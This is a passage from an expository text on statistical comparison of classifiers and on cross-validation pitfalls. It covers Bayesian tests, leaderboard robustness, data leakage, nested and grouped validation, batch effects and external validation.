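With the prior they chose, the posterior for a single data set is numerically the same as the distribution used in Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test. The improvement therefore comes from testing whether the gap exceeds one point, which a conventional equivalence test can also do.

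For many data sets, Benavoli and colleagues offer a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test:

1. Calculate the average gap on each data set, and add an artificial data set with a gap of zero to represent the prior.
2. Draw random weights for the data sets that add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 for each real data set and 0.5 for the artificial one.
3. Take every pair of data sets, including each one paired with itself, and average their two gaps. Add the product of their weights to the total for "first better", "equivalent" or "second better", depending on whether that average lies outside the one-point region, and on which side.
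4. Repeat the draw many times (they used 150,000) and report how often each total is the largest.

They also propose a hierarchical model, which treats the true gaps on the individual data sets as draws from a common distribution. It accounts for how uncertain each cross-validated gap is and pulls noisy gaps towards the others. In the table, hidden naive Bayes is another relative of naive Bayes, while J48 and its variant grafted J48 build decision trees. The last two columns give the probabilities that the first algorithm is better, that the two are equivalent and that the second is better.

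| Pair | Wilcoxon p-value | Bayesian signed-rank test | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, AODE | 0.000001 | 0.00, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.00, 0.28, 0.72 |
| Naive Bayes, J48 | 0.46 | 0.23, 0.00, 0.77 | 0.20, 0.01, 0.79 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.65 | 0.00, 0.96, 0.04 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| AODE, J48 | 0.08 | 0.91, 0.03, 0.06 | 0.46, 0.51, 0.03 |
| J48, grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |

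The two versions of J48 differ by a statistically significant amount but are equivalent in practice. Two other pairs of classifiers both have high p-values, 0.46 and 0.65, but the Bayesian tests show equivalence in only one of them.

AODE beat naive Bayes by more than a point on 24 of the 54 data sets, the gap was within a point on 27, and naive Bayes led by more than a point on three. The 0.90 for AODE is therefore not the share of data sets on which it wins by more than a point. AODE comes out ahead because averaging pairs of gaps gives its large wins more influence. Under a Bayesian sign test, which gives every data set the same influence, the probability that equivalence is the most common result would be about 0.7.

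The result also depends on the choice of Bayesian test. For AODE and J48, the probability of equivalence rises from 0.03 to 0.51 when the hierarchical model allows for noise in the cross-validated differences between the classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues prefer the hierarchical model because it uses more of the information. Both methods predict the result on the next data set, so they also require the benchmark collection to represent the problems people will face later.

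### Confidence curves, replication and the chance of winning

A researcher can also show the size and precision of a gap without a prior. A confidence curve, which dates back to work by Birnbaum in 1961, plots each possible size of the true gap against the p-value for the hypothesis that the gap has that size. The curve peaks at the observed gap. At a height of 0.05 it spans the 95% confidence interval, and at 0.5 it spans the 50% interval. To draw the curve for cross-validated results, the researcher calculates intervals at many confidence levels with the standard error from Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test.

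For hepatitis, the curve is narrow, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.4 points in AODE's favour. For the squash data, the curve is wide, and the interval runs from about 16 points in AODE's favour to 5 points against it. There, a lead of 11.2 points has the same p-value as no lead, 0.30, so someone who accepts "no difference" because of that p-value has equal reason to accept a lead of 11.2 points. Drawing a separate curve for each data set also avoids treating the collection as a random sample, but the researcher must then judge many curves and gets no single overall result.

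A significant result may not appear again if the experiment is repeated. Oh cites a 2024 paper by Berrar, which found that classification experiments with p-values just below the cut-off have a low probability of replication. A calculation shows why. If the true gap equals the observed one, a result with a p-value of 0.05 has only a 50% chance of being significant in a second experiment of the same size. With a p-value of 0.005, the chance is about 80%. Both figures are too high if researchers publish only their significant results, because the published gaps then tend to exceed the true ones.

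Bouthillier and colleagues suggested in 2021 that researchers report P(A > B), the probability that algorithm A outperforms B in a given run, and claim superiority only if it is at least 0.75. To estimate it, a researcher runs both algorithms repeatedly, with a new random data split and new random starting values each time, and counts A's wins. If A wins 38 of 50 runs, the estimate is 0.76, with a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.87 if one treats the runs as independent. P(A > B) does not grow just because there are more runs. But it ignores the size of each win, so a tiny but consistent lead would pass the threshold.

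### Reasons to keep significance tests

Demšar knew in 2006 that some statisticians wanted to abolish significance tests. He replied that tests give some reassurance that published results are not random, provided researchers perform them correctly and draw conclusions cautiously. He also thought a test should not decide whether a paper gets published, and that other merits of an algorithm might matter more than a gain in accuracy. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) kept his approach and proposed more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs of classifiers.

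The alternatives to p-values also involve arbitrary choices. A one-point region of equivalence is as much a convention as a 0.05 cut-off, although readers can more easily judge whether one point matters to them. Benavoli and colleagues concede that reducing a posterior to a decision at 95% brings back some of the black-and-white thinking they criticise. Significance tests can also be corrected for multiple comparisons, which limits how often a researcher who makes many of them will report a difference that does not exist. The Bayesian tests have no such correction, and Benavoli and colleagues rely on the region of equivalence to reduce false alarms.

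A p-value is therefore still useful for checking whether one classifier's lead could be due to chance, but by itself it is a poor summary of a benchmark. A table of the differences in performance, with uncertainty intervals, would let readers decide for themselves which differences are large enough to matter.

### How well do leaderboard rankings hold up?

Many benchmarks rank models by average score alone. Oh examined ten public leaderboards as they stood at the end of 2025, covering language models, speech recognition, images, video, tabular data and forecasting. He compared every pair among the top 20 models on each leaderboard (the top 14 on the two forecasting ones), for 1,702 pairs in all. For each pair, he checked three properties that readers might expect of the model with the better average. In the table, δ is that model's lead on a single task.

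| Diagnostic | Definition | Fails if | Pairs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Average of δ divided by its standard deviation across tasks | 0.2 or less | 26% |
| Win rate | Share of tasks with δ above zero | 0.6 or less | 38% |
| Breakdown point | Smallest share of tasks whose removal erases the lead | 0.2 or less | 47% |
| Any of the three | | | 52% |

C4.5 with m tuned would pass all three against the untuned version. The effect size is 0.76, and the tuned version does better on 10 of 14 data sets. One would have to remove the eight data sets with its best results to reverse the ranking, so the breakdown point is 57%.

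Failures were most common among the strongest models. On HELM MMLU, a test of language models in 57 subjects, 53% of pairs among the top ten failed at least one check, compared with 20% among the top 60. The failure rate also depended on how error was measured. On the same forecasting tasks, 62% of pairs failed when the leaderboard averaged absolute errors and 75% when it averaged squared errors, which give extreme tasks more influence.

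The finding that more than half of the pairs fail depends slightly on the thresholds. The share drops from 52% to 49% if the model with the better average only has to win more than half the tasks. Oh writes that the rate stays above 50% on every benchmark even with the most lenient setting of any one threshold, but in his own results the rate is below 50% on four of the ten benchmarks at the default settings.

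Most of the failures are on the breakdown-point check, which has the strictest threshold. If the leads are normally distributed across tasks, a model needs an effect size above 0.25 to pass the win-rate check and about 0.35 to pass this check. The breakdown-point check also removes the winner's best tasks, which is much harsher than removing tasks at random. It is fairer to say that about half of the leads are small or uneven by these standards.

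The diagnostics do not replace a test of whether a lead could be due to chance, because none of them accounts for the number of tasks.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Pairs with Wilcoxon p below 0.05 | Pairs that fail a diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 57 | 75% | 39% |
| Open ASR (speech) | 8 | 9% | 46% |
| TabArena, two-class problems | 30 | 44% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), squared error | 72 | 65% | 75% |

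On the speech leaderboard, at least 45% of pairs pass all three diagnostics but are not significantly different, because eight data sets are too few to rule out luck. On the forecasting leaderboard, at least 39% of pairs are significantly different but fail a diagnostic. Its 72 tasks are also not independent observations, because they use only 18 data sets, each at four forecast lengths.

A low win rate may mean only that the tasks require different strengths. Oh takes no position on whether this variety is a fault in a benchmark. He asks authors to match their wording to their evidence, for example by writing that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" and reporting its win rate and effect size. A user who cares only about average performance can reasonably pick the model with the best average.

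TabArena, a regularly updated benchmark of 51 tabular data sets, repeats nested cross-validation (with an inner loop that chooses settings) so that its ranking depends less on lucky splits. The number of repetitions varies with the data set. TabArena combines the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%. In Oh's separate analysis of TabArena's 30 two-class data sets, the top two models differed by only 0.0001 in average AUC.

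Repeating cross-validation cannot show how the ranking would change with different data sets. The bootstrap can estimate this by repeatedly drawing data sets from the collection at random, with replacement, and recalculating the ranking each time. The forecasting benchmark FEV-Bench publishes bootstrap intervals for its win rates, and according to Oh, they show that the leading models are often statistically indistinguishable.

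## When does a good cross-validation score fail to hold on new data?

A cross-validation score is a fair guide to performance on new patients only if the test patients played no part in building the classifier and resemble the patients it will later classify. Leakage breaks the first condition by letting training use information that would not be available when predicting real new cases. Confounding and change over time break the second. In either case, the score can be high and the same on every repetition even though the classifier is useless for new patients.

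### Choosing measurements on all the data

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 gene measurements from each of 200 people, about half of whom have cancer. The researcher picks the 20 genes with the smallest p-values in the whole data set, then runs ten-fold cross-validation on a logistic regression that uses only those genes. The genes and diagnoses in this example, which comes from Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation*, are random numbers, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%.

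Among 1,000 random genes, about 20 will have p-values below 0.02 by chance. In those genes, the average gap between the ill and the healthy is almost 0.4 standard deviations. This chance gap among the 200 people also appears in the held-out folds, because the researcher used the held-out people's data to choose the genes. By a rough calculation, cross-validation would give an error rate of 20% to 25%. If the researcher chooses the genes again within each training set, the estimate rises to about 50%, because chance gaps among the 180 people in the training set do not carry over to the other 20.

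Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured this effect on real tumours. One data set had 62 colon tissue samples and 2,000 genes. When they chose genes using all the samples, three genes were enough for a leave-one-out error of 6.5%. When they repeated the selection inside each of ten folds, the error was about 15%. On a set of leukaemia samples, the same change raised the error from zero to about 5%. The 15% may still be slightly too low because, to save computing time, they had first used all the samples to narrow the 2,000 genes to 400.

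### Choosing settings on all the data

The same thing happens when a researcher cross-validates many settings of an algorithm and reports the score of the best one. Suppose K settings are equally good and each estimated error is as likely to fall below the true error as above it. If the estimates were independent, the chance that the lowest one is too low would be

1 − (1/2)^K

which is 99.9% for ten settings. Estimates from the same patients are not independent, so the real chance is smaller, but the bias is always in the direction of optimism.

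Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias on noise. Each of their simulated data sets had 40 samples, 20 per class, with random values for 6,000 genes. They tuned two algorithms by cross-validation and tested each tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples. For shrunken centroids, which assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average, the lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8%. For a support vector machine it averaged 41.7%, even though they selected its genes properly within each training set. The true error was 50% for both. In more than a fifth of the data sets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

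The bias is usually smaller when the sample is larger and the features do predict the class. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned an algorithm with only two settings on 13 benchmark data sets, most with several hundred training cases. On every data set, tuning once on all the data gave a lower ten-fold error than tuning within each fold, by between 0.02 and 1.2 percentage points. These gaps are small compared with the 8 to 12 points that Varma and Simon found, but Cawley and Talbot point out that competing algorithms often differ by no more than this.

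Too much tuning can also make the classifier itself worse. Cawley and Talbot simulated 1,000 data sets of 64 cases each and adjusted the settings step by step to reduce the cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but the average error on new cases began to rise after 30 to 40 steps.

Researchers often cite these two papers for the problem of tuning, but the distinction between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one is older. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone was the first to draw it clearly. Cawley and Talbot also credit his 1974 paper with the remedy, under the name "double cross".

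### Nested cross-validation

That remedy, now usually called nested cross-validation, treats the choice of settings as part of training. (It is not the method of Bates and colleagues with the same name.) If the clinic had 20 candidate settings, it would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the 200 patients into ten stratified outer folds and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other 180 patients into five inner folds and cross-validate each of the 20 settings on them. Repeat any selection of measurements in every inner training set.
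3. Take the setting with the lowest inner error and use it to train a classifier on all 180 patients.
4. Predict the 20 patients set aside and record the errors.
5. Do the same for the other nine outer folds, then average the errors recorded in step 4 over all 200 patients. The inner errors play no part in this average.
6. To get the classifier for actual use, run steps 2 and 3 once on all 200 patients.

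The first five steps take 10 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 1,010 fits. The ten outer rounds may produce different settings, so the result describes the whole procedure, including the tuning, rather than any one setting. Baygin and colleagues consider nesting unnecessary if the researcher fixed everything in advance, or has a large test set and uses it only once. Nesting stops working if the researcher runs it on several procedures and reports the best outer score, because that score has then been used to choose the procedure.

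Using nested cross-validation on data with ten informative genes, Varma and Simon estimated the support vector machine's error at 35.3% on average, when its true error was 32.0%. On pure noise, they estimated the error of shrunken centroids at 54.2%, when the true error was 50%. Leaving out one sample at a time in the outer loop is a likelier cause of the excess than the one they give, which is training on 39 samples instead of 40, because on pure noise the true error is 50% whatever the size of the training set. Leaving out one sample at a time also produced the AUC of zero in an earlier example.

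### Several records from one patient

Suppose the clinic had measured every patient six times and randomly split the 1,200 records into ten folds. For almost every test record, the training set would contain another record of the same patient. A nearest-neighbour classifier would find that record and copy its label. It would be right nearly every time even if the measurements had nothing to do with the disease, as long as they varied more between patients than within them. That accuracy would not hold for new patients, because the training set would contain none of their records.

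The solution is grouped cross-validation, which keeps all of a patient's records in the same fold. If the clinic also tunes the algorithm, the inner folds have to keep each patient's records together too, or the tuning will favour settings that are good at recognising individual patients. Grouping means that stratification can only be approximate, because a patient's many records cannot be split between folds to balance the classes.

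Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, audited three public data sets on Parkinson's disease to see how much the score depends on the testing procedure. They changed the procedure but kept the same data and the same type of model, an elastic net, which is a regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets some to zero.

| Data | Task | Flawed procedure | Score | Sound procedure | Score |
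|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 voice recordings of 32 people | Detect the disease | Recordings split at random | AUC 0.892 | Each person in one fold | AUC 0.693 |
| 5,875 home voice recordings of 42 patients | Predict severity | Recordings split at random | R² 0.106 | Each person in one fold | R² −0.065 |
| Blood samples from 59 people | Detect the disease | 50 gene probes chosen on all the data | AUC 0.998 | Probes chosen within training folds | AUC 0.711 |

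The paper's main figure for the first data set is a smaller drop, from 0.892 to 0.780. That comparison also changed the class weighting and the size of the test sets, so the drop to 0.693 is a better measure of the effect of grouping, though still a rough one because only eight of the 32 people were healthy. When the team resampled whole people, the 95% interval for the drop was 0.09 to 0.33. The interval from Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test, which used averages within folds, just included zero.

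On the home recordings, the model's average error for a new patient was 9.1 points on the severity scale, slightly worse than the 8.9 points from a rule that predicts the average severity for everyone. A random forest did even worse, so the linear model's poor result was not simply due to inflexibility. Splitting recordings at random also had a much more serious effect here than in the first data set, where some ability to detect the disease probably remains.

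The scikit-learn function GroupKFold assigns people to folds by how many records they have. In the audit, Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the voice data ten times and got the same folds each time. A researcher who repeats grouped cross-validation this way may therefore be averaging ten copies of one result.

Keeping each patient's data together is right for a tool that will diagnose new patients. For a hearing aid or a brain-controlled computer that adapts to one user, it is reasonable to train on that person's earlier recordings and test on later ones. Baygin and colleagues recommend deciding first what will be new when people use the classifier, then choosing the split.

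### Scaling, filling gaps and oversampling before the split

Preparing the data before dividing it, for example by oversampling, can also cause leakage. The clinic could balance its classes by including each of its 20 ill patients' records nine times, to match its 180 healthy records. If it then divided the 360 records at random into ten folds, nearly every ill test record would have an identical copy in the training set.

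Suppose the measurements are pure noise and the clinic uses a nearest-neighbour classifier. It would label every ill test record correctly by finding the record's copy. A healthy test record has no copy, and its nearest neighbour would be one of about 162 healthy patients or 20 ill ones, so the classifier would label about 89% of healthy records correctly. The cross-validated accuracy would be nearly 95%. On new patients, it would flag about 10% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, which is no better than flagging patients at random.

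SMOTE leaks in a similar way. If it runs before the split, some of the artificial patients in the training set will closely resemble the test patients they were made from. Balancing only the training part of each split prevents both leaks and leaves the test fold with its natural class proportions.

Filling in missing values can inflate the cross-validation score when the method uses the class labels. If the clinic replaced each missing blood pressure with the average for the patient's own class, every patient with a gap would get one of two values, and the value would reveal the diagnosis. The clinic could not do this for a new patient, whose class is unknown. Filling gaps with the overall average, or scaling each measurement by its overall mean and spread, leaks much less, because these calculations don't use the labels and one patient in 200 barely changes an average. Computing these values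 from the training folds alone takes almost no extra work, so there is no good reason to risk even a small leak.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude from their blood data that selecting probes without using the labels is harmless. The AUC was 0.502 when they chose the 50 most variable probes using everyone's data and 0.518 when they used only the training folds. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. When they chose 1,000 probes in the same way, the elastic net set every coefficient to zero, and leakage cannot improve the score of a classifier that doesn't use the measurements.

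Leakage is common across the sciences. Datta and Miranda Soberanis report that Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey found it in 17 fields. The most common forms were preparing the full data set before splitting it and dependence between training and test cases. Because the survey catalogued known cases, it shows how widespread the problem is but not what share of published studies have it.

### When something else follows the labels

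A cross-validation score can be meaningless even without any leakage. Suppose a specialist hospital measured all the clinic's ill patients and a general practice measured all the healthy ones, using different machines. A classifier could learn to tell the machines apart and appear to detect the disease. Differences between groups of samples caused by the equipment, staff or day of processing are called batch effects.

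*Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* (Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi, 2014) took real gene measurements, divided the samples into two groups with no true difference between them, and added a simulated batch effect to some of the genes. It tested four algorithms by nested, stratified cross-validation, with gene selection inside the folds. When each batch contained equal shares of both groups, the estimated error was close to the true 50%. The estimate fell as the batches matched the groups more closely. When they matched completely, the estimate was 0%, but the error on external data without the batch effect was still about 50%.

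They also tried to remove the batch effect with ComBat, a program that adjusts each gene's average and spread in each batch. When batches and groups partly overlapped, the estimates were still too optimistic, because they had set ComBat to preserve differences between the groups and part of the batch effect looked like one. When the overlap was complete, the estimated error was often far above 50%. ComBat had made the two groups' averages equal over the whole data set, so a gene that was higher in one group among the training samples had to be lower in that group among the test samples. But in simulations where some genes truly differed between the groups and the overlap was modest, the correction improved the classifiers, and cross-validation gave a fair estimate of their error.

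If all the ill patients were measured on one machine and all the healthy people on another, no way of splitting the data can show whether the disease affects the gene measurements or only the machine does. Both explanations could produce exactly the same 200 records, so any calculation on those records would give the same answer in either case. Telling them apart requires new information, such as measurements of ill patients on the machine used for the healthy people.

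When batch and diagnosis overlap only partly, researchers can still test their effects separately. In the audit's blood data, nobody had recorded the batches, but the file names contained enrolment codes. These divided the samples into one group with 18 patients and 18 healthy people and another with 22 patients and one healthy person. Datta and Miranda Soberanis tested whether gene activity could identify the group among the Parkinson's patients alone, where the disease could not explain a difference, and found that it could, with an AUC of 0.906. They then tested diagnosis within the balanced group and got an AUC of 0.838, about the same as for all 59 people. This similarity is reassuring, although with 36 samples the 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 1.

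The choice of negative cases can have the same effect as a batch. Abbas, Mohie-Eldin and EL-Manzalawy (2015), in *Assessing the Effects of Data Selection and Representation*, studied classifiers that find promoters, the stretches of bacterial DNA where the reading of a gene begins. There are no verified examples of non-promoters, so researchers make them up or take them from other parts of the genome. A naive Bayes classifier that counted four-letter sequences had a cross-validated AUC of 0.87 when the non-promoters were random strings of letters. Its AUC was only 0.58 to 0.65 on new promoters mixed with real non-coding DNA, because it had mostly learned to distinguish bacterial DNA from random letters.

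Testing on independent data did not reveal the problem by itself, since the AUC was again 0.87 on new promoters mixed with new random strings. A second classifier, which used the position of each pair of letters, also scored 0.87 on that test. The two differed only when Abbas and colleagues replaced the random strings with non-coding DNA, which a biologist would actually encounter. There the second classifier kept an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83.

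### Other hospitals and later years

A classifier can also fail on new data collected under different conditions. Another hospital may have different equipment, see patients at an earlier stage of the disease or define the disease differently. The same hospital may replace its machines or change its treatments. Researchers can test for some of these problems by holding out all the data from certain hospitals or periods.

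A researcher can hold out hospitals by training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital. Folds that mix patients from every hospital instead measure how well the classifier predicts new patients at hospitals already in its training data. Baygin and colleagues advise against averaging the two results. They also warn that ten thousand images from three hospitals provide only three trials of a move to a new hospital, so the three hospitals' separate results are more informative than a narrow interval based on the number of images.

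Time-ordered validation trains a classifier on earlier patients and tests it on later ones, as Okuma and colleagues did with attendance at the day-care unit. If the clinic's records covered five years, researchers could train the classifier on the first three and test it on the fourth, then train it on the first four and test it on the fifth. With random folds, a classifier trained partly on patients from the fifth year could be tested on patients from the second, which can never happen in practice.

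External validation means testing a finished classifier, with its threshold fixed, on data from a different source. If the researcher adjusts the classifier after seeing the result, those data have become training data, and the next check needs new data.

| Unit held out for testing | What the score estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | Performance on new records from known patients | Recognition of individuals |
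| Whole patients | Performance on new patients from the same source | Anything peculiar to the hospital |
| Whole hospitals | Performance at a new hospital of a similar kind | Flaws that all the hospitals share |
| Later periods | Performance after changes like those in the records | Changes that have not happened yet |
| An external data set | Performance in that place and period | Differences at other places |

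The clinic needs only a patient number and a date for grouping and time-ordering. External validation requires a partner hospital with enough ill patients, because a test with only ten would leave the true positive rate almost as uncertain as the clinic's first hold-out test did. A poor external result may mean that the classifier learned something false or that the new patients are harder to diagnose.

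### Significance tests on flawed scores

A significance test does not protect against any of these mistakes. In the example with 1,000 random genes, an error rate of 25% means 150 correct predictions out of 200. The binomial p-value for that result is below one in a billion, although the classifier has learned nothing. A permutation test would expose the mistake only if the researcher chose the genes again after every shuffle, as described earlier.

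Cawley and Talbot showed that hypothesis tests comparing classifiers have the same weakness. They compared three algorithms on their 13 benchmarks, tuning each one separately for every training set, and found little difference between them. Then they changed how they tuned one algorithm, kernel ridge regression, using a procedure that many published studies had used. It tunes on the first five training sets and applies the median of the chosen settings to all the others. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test now found kernel ridge regression significantly better than both rivals, although only its tuning had changed. Part of the advantage came from test cases that had already been used in tuning, but a simulation without this reuse still favoured the median settings, because a median of five choices varies less than a single choice.

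The permutation test also fails to reveal confounding, as in the study whose participants always imagined speaking before visualising. When the batches match the labels completely, the real score is 100%, the shuffled scores average about 50%, and the p-value is as small as the number of shuffles allows, even though the classifier may have detected only the machine.

If the researcher knows the batches, shuffling labels only within each batch removes this error. If batches and labels overlap completely, every patient in a batch has the same label, so shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is 1. That result is correct because the data can't separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the machine. To separate them, the clinic would have to measure both ill and healthy patients on each machine.
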